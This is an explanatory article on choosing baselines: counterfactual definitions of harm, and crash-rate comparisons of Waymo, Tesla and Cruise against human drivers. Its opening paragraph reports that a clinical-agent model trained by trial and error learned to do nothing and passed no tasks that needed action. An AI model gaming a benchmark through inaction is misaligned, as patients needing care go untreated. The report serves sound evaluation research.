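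An agent that does nothing can also score misleadingly well. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) examined a test in which AI agents handle 600 tasks using patient records. An agent that stopped immediately, without looking at anything, passed 41.7% of the tasks because many patients needed no intervention. When the researchers trained a model on these tasks by trial and error, within 200 training steps it passed none of the tasks that required action. They then balanced the tasks that did and did not require action, which cut the idle agent's score to 8.9%.

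### Defaults in definitions of harm

Philosophers and computer scientists who try to define harm need a baseline too. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula by comparing the action a with a default action:

harm of a = expected value of max(0, U_default − U_a)

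Here U_a is how well off a person is after *a*, and U_default is how well off the same person would have been after the default. The formula compares outcomes person by person, so a gain for one patient cannot cancel a loss for another.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%, but they observe that doctors prefer treatment 1. In their model, three independent traits determine whether each patient survives. Half of patients would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2.

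With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms the patients who are allergic but would have recovered untreated, who make up 10% of all patients (0.2 × 0.5). The same model gives the results for the other two defaults.

| Default | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
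| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |

If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 becomes the harmful one, even though neither treatment's survival rate has changed. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die after receiving it but are not allergic to treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients.

The figure of 10% also depends on the traits being independent. Treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients if every allergic patient would have recovered untreated, and nobody if none of them would have. A trial that recorded only survival would give the same results in all three cases.

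Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm relative to a default utility, a level of well-being, instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level for them and some alternative would have led to a better one. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and the default includes one, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. They regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows the source of disagreements about harm.

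In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues applied the approach to the two treatments, with being cured as the default. With this default, treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but would have survived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all 20% of patients it kills, including those who would have died of the disease anyway, because under the paper's definition of causation a treatment can cause a death that would have happened without it. Under the simpler but-for test, both treatments would harm 16%, so the paper's ranking of the two comes from its definition of causation, not from the default.

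In another of their examples, which treatment is less harmful depends on the default. Medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery gives a full cure, with a utility of 1, but might kill the patient, with a utility of 0. Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, medication does 0.5 of harm and surgery an expected 0.1. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery an expected 0.05.

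Beckers and colleagues object that, with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so leaving patients untreated would be preferable to treatment 2. That follows if the doctor's only aim is to minimise harm. Richens and colleagues instead subtract harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from expected utility. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is better unless λ exceeds 3. They add that a default action is harmless only compared with itself, and that a different question may call for a different default. If a doctor's guidelines require treatment 1, that is the default and neglecting patients harms 30% of them, whereas the default for a passer-by with no duty of care is no treatment.

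Richens and colleagues give their own counterexample. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and he is then robbed by a thief who would have stayed away if Bob had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after being robbed. But then Alice has harmed Bob too, because he would have been better off with the clubs. Using a default action avoids this result, because one can simply say that Alice keeps her clubs by default.

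Beckers and colleagues give an example of a driverless car in which the two approaches lead to a similar dispute. The car is on course to hit a stationary vehicle within 8 seconds, but its designers allow drivers 10 seconds to take over. It therefore steers into a safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, who is injured. Suppose being unhurt is worth 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the vehicle 0. Steering into the fence left Bob 0.5 better off than doing nothing would have. Bob says he would have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he is right, steering into the fence left him 0.5 worse off than an alert would have.

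Beckers and colleagues take being unhurt as the default utility and conclude that the car harmed Bob in either case. However, they call the harm "strict" only if the alternative would not have been even worse for him. The manufacturer gave the car only two options and can reply that the other one was a worse crash. Bob adds a third option, and compared with that option the harm is strict. Their definition does not settle whether the third option was really available, which depends on what Bob could have done in less than 8 seconds.

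## Comparing driverless cars with matched human drivers

Analysts compare the crash record of driverless taxis on public roads with a human benchmark, which is an adjusted crash rate for human drivers. Most of the evidence is about Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Waymo's researchers developed the benchmark and did most of the studies that use it.

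### Building the benchmark

The basic rate is simple:

human crash rate = vehicles involved in crashes ÷ miles driven

In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated crash rates from police crash records and government estimates of miles driven. They all work for Waymo, but both sources are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

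The numerator of the crash rate counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which involve an average of 1.78 vehicles each in the US. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless taxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either of them. An analyst who used one crash per 200 miles as the human rate would conclude that the taxi was twice as dangerous. Scanlon and colleagues found this mistake in five earlier publications.

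They then removed heavy vehicles and motorcycles, since Waymo's taxis are passenger cars. They also removed freeways, because the taxis carried passengers only on ordinary streets at the time. The table shows how each step changed the 2022 rate per million miles. The last two rows add estimates of crashes that drivers never reported to the police.

| Step | US | Phoenix | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
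|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 1.86 | 2.00 | 2.59 | 1.45 |
| Vehicles in those crashes | 3.29 | 3.91 | 4.24 | 2.63 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 3.43 | 3.93 | 4.39 | 2.81 |
| Ordinary streets only | 4.10 | 4.31 | 5.86 | 3.39 |
| With unreported crashes, lower estimate | 8.94 | 9.43 | 10.49 | 6.84 |
| With unreported crashes, higher estimate | 19.8 | 21.0 | 17.6 | 13.8 |

Each matching step raises the human crash rate, which makes a driverless car look better. The steps are reasonable, but they can change whether the car looks safer than human drivers. A San Francisco fleet with 4.5 crashes per million miles would crash 37% more often than the average US vehicle (3.29) but 23% less often than passenger cars on the city's streets (5.86).

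Some parts of a city are also more dangerous than others. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, another Waymo paper, adjusted for this by weighting each area by how much the taxis drive there:

benchmark = Σ (area's share of the taxis' miles) × (human crash rate in that area)

In a hypothetical city, human drivers crash 6 times per million miles in the centre and 2 times in the suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 2.8. If driverless taxis do 70% of their driving there, the human benchmark weighted to match is 4.8. Taxis that crash 3.5 times per million miles would have a crash rate 25% higher than the city's average but 27% lower than that of human drivers on the same mix of streets.

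Waymo's safety page uses this weighting. Its benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, compared with the unweighted county figure of 5.82 in the 2023 paper. Its benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles are 8% and 10% higher than the county figures. Weighting is probably the main reason for these differences, although the service areas have also changed.

The page does not adjust for time of day, because its mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so an all-day average is too low a benchmark for a fleet that does more of its driving at night than people do. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used a new source of mileage data to fill this gap. Waymo (2026) matched locations, days and hours over 127 million miles and reported 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would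 have had. More than half of the difference, 189 crashes, came between 8 pm and 4 am. Some of that is probably due to drunk and tired drivers, whom the benchmark includes.

### Crashes that nobody reported

In a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Blincoe and colleagues estimated that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are not reported to the police. To correct for the unreported injury crashes, analysts divide the reported number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

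For property damage, the size of the correction is very uncertain. A study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving put the unreported share at 84% instead of 60%. Correcting for a 60% share multiplies the reported number by 2.5, while correcting for 84% multiplies it by 6.25, which is why the last two rows of the table are so far apart. A car with 12 crashes of any severity per million miles would have a crash rate 34% above the lower US benchmark and 39% below the higher one. Scanlon and colleagues advise caution with this outcome and prefer more serious ones, such as crashes in which an airbag deploys, because fewer of those go unreported.

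The correction for unreported crashes matters less for injuries. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars, 82% below its human benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The correction uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and the true share may differ between cities.

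Waymo doesn't adjust its human benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments to account for underreporting, so those benchmarks may be too low. When San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records, it found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants.

### Waymo's results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the first 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. The version still on Waymo's website gave a rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark of 2.80. The version accepted by a journal raised Waymo's rate to 0.6 and lowered the difference to 80%. Over 7.14 million miles, Waymo's two rates amount to about 3 and about 4 crashes, compared with 20 at the benchmark rate, so one crash was enough to change the result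 by five percentage points.

The advantage was smaller for less serious crashes. Waymo's cars had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, 55% fewer than the 4.68 for human drivers. For crashes with any damage, three of the six comparisons showed no statistically significant difference.

A follow-up by the same team covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent study of automated driving systems (ADS). Waymo's page now covers 271.3 million miles, through June 2026, and has a similar pattern. The table compares the number of injury crashes of several types with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

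| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the benchmark's. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver ran into a stationary taxi.

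Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the about 58 expected for human drivers. This difference has grown slightly with mileage. Waymo reported that it was 92% after 170 million miles and, in Waymo (2026), 94% after 220 million. The difference for all injury crashes was 82% each time.

The March figures also imply 3 serious crashes, so Waymo seems to have driven another 51 million miles without adding one. The count may change, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. With a total of only 3, a few late reports would make a noticeable difference. The page also pools every mile since the service began, so a recent change in safety would show up slowly in the overall rate.

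In June 2025, Waymo refocused its crash data page on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Figures for minor crashes can still be downloaded. Waymo explains that severe crashes matter more and are easier to count consistently. Scanlon and colleagues had recommended this focus. In the 2023 study, though, Waymo's advantage was smallest for minor crashes.

### Counting the same crashes on both sides

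Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving their automated cars. Until June 2025, they had to report contact that caused any damage. One report was about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers seldom report such events, and Waymo says that nobody can yet estimate a comparable human figure with much certainty.

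The main study from outside the company comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor crashes from the automated side instead of correcting the human figures for under-reporting. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They disregarded the cost of the cars' exposed sensors, which a light knock can break. They kept 159 crashes, or 22%.

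Leaving out crashes that a person would not have reported to the police reverses the result. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 crashes and drove about 50 million miles, a rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so by this comparison the driverless cars crashed 83% more often. Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 64 of the 372 crashes. Counting only those 64 gives a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate.

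| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported to NHTSA | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police report likely or possible | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police report likely | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

These judgements are subjective, but only very large errors would change the direction of the result. Waymo would match the human rate if 203 of its crashes counted, which would mean Teoh and colleagues had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 they left out. They also checked their decisions against signs of police involvement in the reports. These signs appeared in 16% of the crashes they excluded, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of those they considered clearly reportable.

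Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The San Francisco result depends heavily on the area used for the human comparison. Teoh and colleagues compared the taxis with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, where the human rate was 2.40 per million miles. Waymo mostly drove in San Francisco County, for which Scanlon and colleagues had calculated a human rate of 5.86. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 35% below the urban-area rate and 73% below the county rate. The county is the closer match, although its rate covers only 2022, while the urban-area rate covers three years. Teoh and colleagues chose urban areas partly because official mileage data are already reported by urban area.

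The overall figure also weights the four cities by how much people drive in them. Weighting them by Waymo's miles instead would lower the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and reduce the difference from 68% to 67%.

The IIHS study isn't completely independent of Waymo's. It uses Waymo's mileage figures for the taxis, and Teoh and Kidd have co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But it reached a similar conclusion with a different way of matching crashes and without most of the adjustments that raise the human rate. It found that the taxis' injury-crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 82% in Waymo's study.

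Teoh and colleagues caution that a driverless car is not "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. The human rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and a comparison with newer cars, ride-hail drivers or a simulated attentive driver measures something different.

### Towed cars and empty cars

Counting only crashes that required a tow truck is a way to exclude minor ones, but it may exclude fewer of them for driverless cars. A person can often drive a damaged car home, while a driverless car with a broken sensor may need a tow after a slight bump. Jang examined crashes from all the companies that report to NHTSA and found 791 in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

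Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, which doesn't require mileage data. When a tow of any vehicle was enough for a crash to count as serious, same-direction sideswipes made up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, their share was about a third of the human one. The same change took the share of collisions while reversing from 10 times the human share to zero.

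Injury counts have a different problem, because driverless taxis often travel empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. The adjustment is imperfect because cars with passengers may take different routes and travel at different times from empty ones.

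Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the taxi, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle was 82% below the benchmark, which is good evidence that empty cars are not the main reason for its lower crash rate. A city may reasonably count having no one inside on some trips as a safety benefit, because fewer people are exposed to harm, unless the taxis also add traffic. But those empty trips don't make the ride safer for a passenger deciding whether to get in.

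For the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang also compared how often vehicles hit the one ahead with how often they were hit from behind. The ratio was 0.12 for driverless cars and 1 for human drivers. The driverless ratio could be low because these cars rarely run into others, or because their sudden braking causes others to run into them. The IIHS study supports the first explanation. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. The 40% difference is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance.

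### How many miles are enough

Waymo's page lists 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, Austin and Los Angeles because its cars had none in any of these cities. The evidence is stronger in some cities than in others, because it depends on how many such crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. If that number is λ, the chance that they would have none is e^−λ.

Through March 2026, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash. At the benchmark rate of 0.22 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had about a 30% chance (e^−1.2) of having none. The table uses the figures through June.

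| City | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.004% |

Driverless cars in Atlanta would need to travel about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash for that chance to fall to 5%. The result for all the cities together is much firmer, with 3 crashes against 58 expected and a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% fewer crashes.

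Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference from US human drivers. The distance, which the table gives in millions of miles, depends on how rare the outcome is and how much better the cars are.

| Fleet's crash rate compared with human drivers | Any injury | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
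| 10% | 3.5 | 56 | 340 |
| 50% | 15 | 240 | 1,451 |
| 75% | 66 | 1,065 | 6,429 |

Comparing death rates takes far more driving than comparing injury rates. In 2016, RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to that, but RAND's figure applies only if nobody has died.

No company reported a fatal crash of a car at this level of automation during the IIHS study period, which ended in December 2024. This is weak evidence about Waymo's fatality rate, because human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo's page counts deaths under "serious injury or worse" instead of listing them separately, because the company says its taxis have not driven far enough for a statistical comparison.

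A rough calculation supports that view. At the 2022 fatal crash rates for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and the national rate for Austin and Atlanta, human drivers would have been in 7 or 8 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If none of Waymo's 3 serious crashes was fatal, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing as well. If all 3 were fatal, the chance of doing at least as well would be about 6%. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give benchmarks for the 50 most populous US urban areas in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, and Waymo intends to add a separate comparison of fatal crashes to its page.

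## How the result changes with a different human driver

Waymo's researchers compare its taxis with human-driven passenger cars on similar streets. Other companies, journalists and academics have chosen different groups of human drivers, and the same crash record can look good against one group and bad against another.

### The national average

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD). Both can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Since 2018 Tesla has published the average distance its cars travel between crashes. Electrek (2025) reported that in the second quarter of 2025 Teslas averaged 6.69 million miles between crashes with Autopilot and 963,000 without it, while the average US vehicle travelled 702,000. The Autopilot figure is 9.5 times the figure for the average US vehicle,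 and in July 2025 Tesla's finance chief described a car on FSD as ten times safer.

These distances refer to different kinds of crash. A Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management (2026) republished, found that Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed, but took the national rate from crashes that needed a tow truck. Many tow-truck crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan redid the calculation for Reuters with airbag crashes on both sides, and the ratio fell from 10 to about 3.

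Tesla says it considered three federal databases and chose the one for towed vehicles as the closest match, because one of the others consists mostly of minor crashes and the other covers only deaths. According to Reuters, however, the federal data Tesla used also show which crashes deployed an airbag.

That database also doesn't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does. Tesla therefore took the ratio between the two collision rates from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the national rate. The resulting "US average" is one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. The ratio between those figures comes from Tesla drivers, who may differ from other Americans.

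### Road type and driver age

Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated that 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of miles in manually driven Teslas and 28% of miles for US drivers in general. The Tesla shares come from a small study, mainly around Boston, and count any road with a speed limit of at least 55 mph as a freeway.

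The table shows how much the choice of human driver can change the result. The human crash rates are per million miles and come from a study that recorded 3,500 American volunteers. The two automated systems are hypothetical.

| Driver | Freeways | Other roads | Share of miles on freeways | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.9 | 7.8 | 28% | 6.7 |
| System A | 3.9 | 7.8 | 93% | 4.1 |
| System B | 4.2 | 8.5 | 93% | 4.5 |

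System A is exactly as safe as human drivers on each kind of road, yet its overall crash rate is 38% lower than theirs. System B crashes 10% more often than human drivers on each kind of road, but still looks 32% safer overall.

Goodall applied this reasoning to Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021, comparing Autopilot with manually driven Teslas that had their active safety features on, such as automatic emergency braking. In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 without. Goodall assumed that Teslas, like the volunteers' cars, crash 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway. That implies Autopilot rates of about 22 on freeways and 45 elsewhere. With the national mix of roads, Autopilot's overall rate would be 38.6. The manual rate rises only to 49.5, because the mix of roads in manual driving was already close to the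 national one.

Autopilot's advantage therefore falls from 51% to 22% in that quarter, and from 43% to 10% over all eleven quarters. In two of those quarters, Autopilot did worse than manual driving.

The ratio of 2.01 is the weakest part of this calculation. It is based on crashes serious enough to report to the police, while Tesla counts crashes that deploy an airbag or similar restraint. The volunteers had airbag crashes about as often on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) as elsewhere (26), and with that ratio Autopilot would keep its whole advantage. But those two rates are based on only about nine crashes. Tesla's later figures for its manually driven cars imply a ratio of about 3, which would leave Autopilot with no advantage in the first quarter of 2021.

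Drivers' ages matter in comparisons with the general public. Fewer than 1% of Tesla owners in one survey were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and drivers under 25 crash about twice as often as average. Goodall estimated that Tesla's crash rates would be 11% higher if its drivers had the national mix of ages. He did not compare Teslas directly with the public, because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

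Tesla has also changed its manual baseline. In January 2023 it revised its old reports, saying it had found duplicate records and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. It also merged the figures for manual driving with and without active safety features. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) showed that the baseline over the same eleven quarters rose from 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles (with the features on) to 71.3. Autopilot's average only moved from 27.6 to 27.0, but it went from 43% below the baseline to 62% below.

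The new baseline is close to 69.7, the old rate for cars with the features off. This is odd, because most drivers leave these features on. Researchers who checked vehicles at service centres found 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on. Goodall considered several explanations but could not choose between them without more data from Tesla.

A changing mix of roads can also make a system seem to be getting worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in less than a year. If FSD crashes three times as often off highways, that shift alone would raise its overall crash rate by 7%. Comparing each road type separately avoids the problem, and Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) at Waymo have calculated separate human crash rates for freeways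 and surface streets.

### Drivers of newer cars

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to the Reuters investigation. Most manufacturers have added features such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in recent years. Comparing FSD with the average vehicle therefore attributes to FSD safety benefits that a buyer could get from many new cars.

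Tesla calls manually driven Teslas the "most direct and statistically valid" comparison. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* shows that FSD's advantage is smaller on that basis. In Tesla's November 2025 figures for highways, cars using FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions. That is 5.9 times the US average of 1.5 million, but only 1.8 times the 5 million miles for manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

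Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts even the 1.8 figure. Drivers may choose FSD for easier trips, and those who pay for it may be more careful or live in places with better roads. Tesla's system can also miss the worst crashes, because a badly damaged car may never send its data. He concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be either safer or more dangerous than manual driving.

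The car's age doesn't seem to be the only difference. Teslas built before 2014 lack the newer features, and Tesla uses them as a stand-in for the ageing national fleet. Yet off the highway they travel 776,000 miles between major collisions, 54% farther than Tesla's US average. Koopman suggests that their owners may be better drivers or drive in safer places, or that Tesla may miss some of their crashes.

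Insurance records offer a baseline that depends less on police reports. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023), a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, used third-party liability claims, which people make when they hold another party responsible for an injury or damage. The human baseline was private cars in the same zip codes. According to Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Waymo's driverless cars had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for private cars, and no injury claims.

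Chen and Shladover point out that Swiss Re had to estimate how far its customers drove, and that the study pooled San Francisco with Phoenix, a very different city. Liability claims also leave out crashes in which the other side was at fault, so they measure how often a driver causes harm more than how often a passenger is in a crash. A baseline of all private cars mixes old and new ones, but insurers know each car's model year and can restrict the baseline to recent cars.

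### Ride-hail drivers

A passenger who takes a robotaxi might otherwise have taken an Uber. In 2023 Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, compared its driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in the city and announced that its cars had been in 65% fewer collisions over their first million miles.

The baseline came from a University of Michigan study of leased ride-hail cars between 2016 and 2018. One team at Michigan followed 1,149 cars over more than 5 million miles, and another at Virginia Tech followed 89 cars over about half a million. Combining their data statistically gave a rate of one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million.

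Chen and Shladover criticised how the study combined the data. Some cars were in both datasets, so a crash whose two records didn't match exactly might have been counted twice. The study also had a "high confidence" crash rate for a small part of San Francisco but used a different, higher rate for the whole city. Both choices could make human drivers look worse.

Another proposed baseline is the crashes that Uber reported to the state of California for trips in San Francisco in 2020, which numbered 2,158 over 139 million miles. Crash rates for the driverless cars were calculated from state and federal records up to August 2023. Waymo had 14 crashes in 1.0 million miles, or 14.1 per million, and Cruise had 44 in 0.73 million miles across its two permits, or 60.5 per million.

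| Ride-hail baseline | Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's reports to the state | 15.5 | 9% lower | 290% higher |
| Michigan cars | 36.2 | 61% lower | 67% higher |
| Virginia Tech cars | 50.5 | 72% lower | 20% higher |
| Michigan study's combined estimate | 64.9 | 78% lower | 7% lower |

All four baselines describe people driving for ride-hail companies in the same city, but the highest is more than four times the lowest. Cruise looks slightly safer than human drivers by the estimate it chose, but almost four times as dangerous by Uber's reports. Even the collision rate Cruise announced, about 23 per million miles, is 46% above the Uber rate.

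Uber's figure is probably too low, because its drivers may not tell the company about every minor crash, while the driverless companies had to report them all. Chen and Shladover also warn that ride-hail drivers are younger than average, more often male and on the road for longer hours, which raises their risk. The robotaxis did more of their driving at night, when they met fewer other road users. At Uber's rate Waymo would have had about 15 crashes instead of 14, so the 9% difference is too small to rule out chance. Cruise's difference from the Uber rate is too large to attribute to chance, though under-reporting by Uber drivers could explain part of it.

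### Sober and attentive drivers

All the baselines so far include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* counts the absence of alcohol, fatigue and speeding as a benefit of its system. Comparing the taxi with a careful driver requires a baseline that excludes drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

That means removing their miles as well as their crashes:

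rate for unimpaired drivers = overall rate × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − m)

where c is the impaired drivers' share of crashed vehicles and m is their share of miles. Police tests give some idea of c for alcohol, but ordinary mileage data don't show who was drunk, so m is much harder to estimate. Distraction is worse, because there is no roadside test for it and drivers have reason to deny it.

Waymo's advantage is large enough to remain under most guesses about how many crashes the excluded human drivers account for. Suppose that impaired drivers account for 30% of crashed vehicles and 2% of miles. Excluding them would lower the human benchmark for injury crashes from 3.77 to 2.69 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 75%. To eliminate the advantage, the excluded drivers would have to account for at least 82% of the human drivers' crashed vehicles. The smaller 35% advantage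 that the IIHS study found in San Francisco would disappear if they accounted for a little over a third.

The analyst also has to remove impaired drivers from the baseline without removing the danger they pose to others. In Waymo's first million driverless miles, its cars had 20 collisions or minor contacts. In more than half, a human driver hit a stationary Waymo car, and in the most severe one, the driver behind was looking at a phone. If an analyst deleted every human crash linked to distraction, the baseline would no longer include crashes in which a distracted driver hit a careful one, but the Waymo data would still include crashes in which a distracted driver hit a Waymo car. A fairer method is to remove only the distracted driver's vehicle from the count and keep the other vehicle.

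Excluding impaired drivers probably matters more for deaths than for minor crashes. Waymo cites research suggesting that crashes are less frequent at night but deaths are more frequent, probably because of alcohol, fatigue and speeding.

### A human supervisor in the car

Tesla's figures for FSD are for cars with a human supervisor. Reuters reported that ten traffic-safety researchers objected to comparing these figures with those for the average driver, because the cars using FSD also have a human driver.

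The combined crash record of a driver and a system is a poor measure of the system alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system makes a mistake that would cause a crash every 20,000 miles, and the driver catches 99% of these mistakes. Together they crash once every 2 million miles. Without the driver, the system would crash 100 times as often. Now suppose an update halves the number of mistakes, but drivers relax and catch only 97%. The pair now crashes once every 1.3 million miles, more often than before, even though the system has improved. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns of this inattention, since supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust such systems too much.

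Data from test cars have the same limitation. In Chen and Shladover's study, automated cars with safety drivers had 15.7 crashes per million miles in San Francisco, almost the same as Uber's 15.5. In 26 of the 145 crashes, the safety driver had taken over just beforehand. Nobody knows how many crashes the safety drivers prevented, because those don't appear in crash reports.

The analyst also has to decide who was driving when control changed hands shortly before a crash. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the 5 seconds before impact. NHTSA requires a report if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. If a driver takes over from FSD 10 seconds before hitting a wall, the crash goes into NHTSA's data, but Tesla doesn't attribute it to FSD.

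### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using a modified version of FSD and, at first, an employee in each car as a safety monitor. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. That is four times the human rate in Tesla's safety report, which is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Against NHTSA's estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles, it is more than eight times as high. TechSpot used a third human figure, one crash every 200,000 miles, to allow for crashes not reported to the police.

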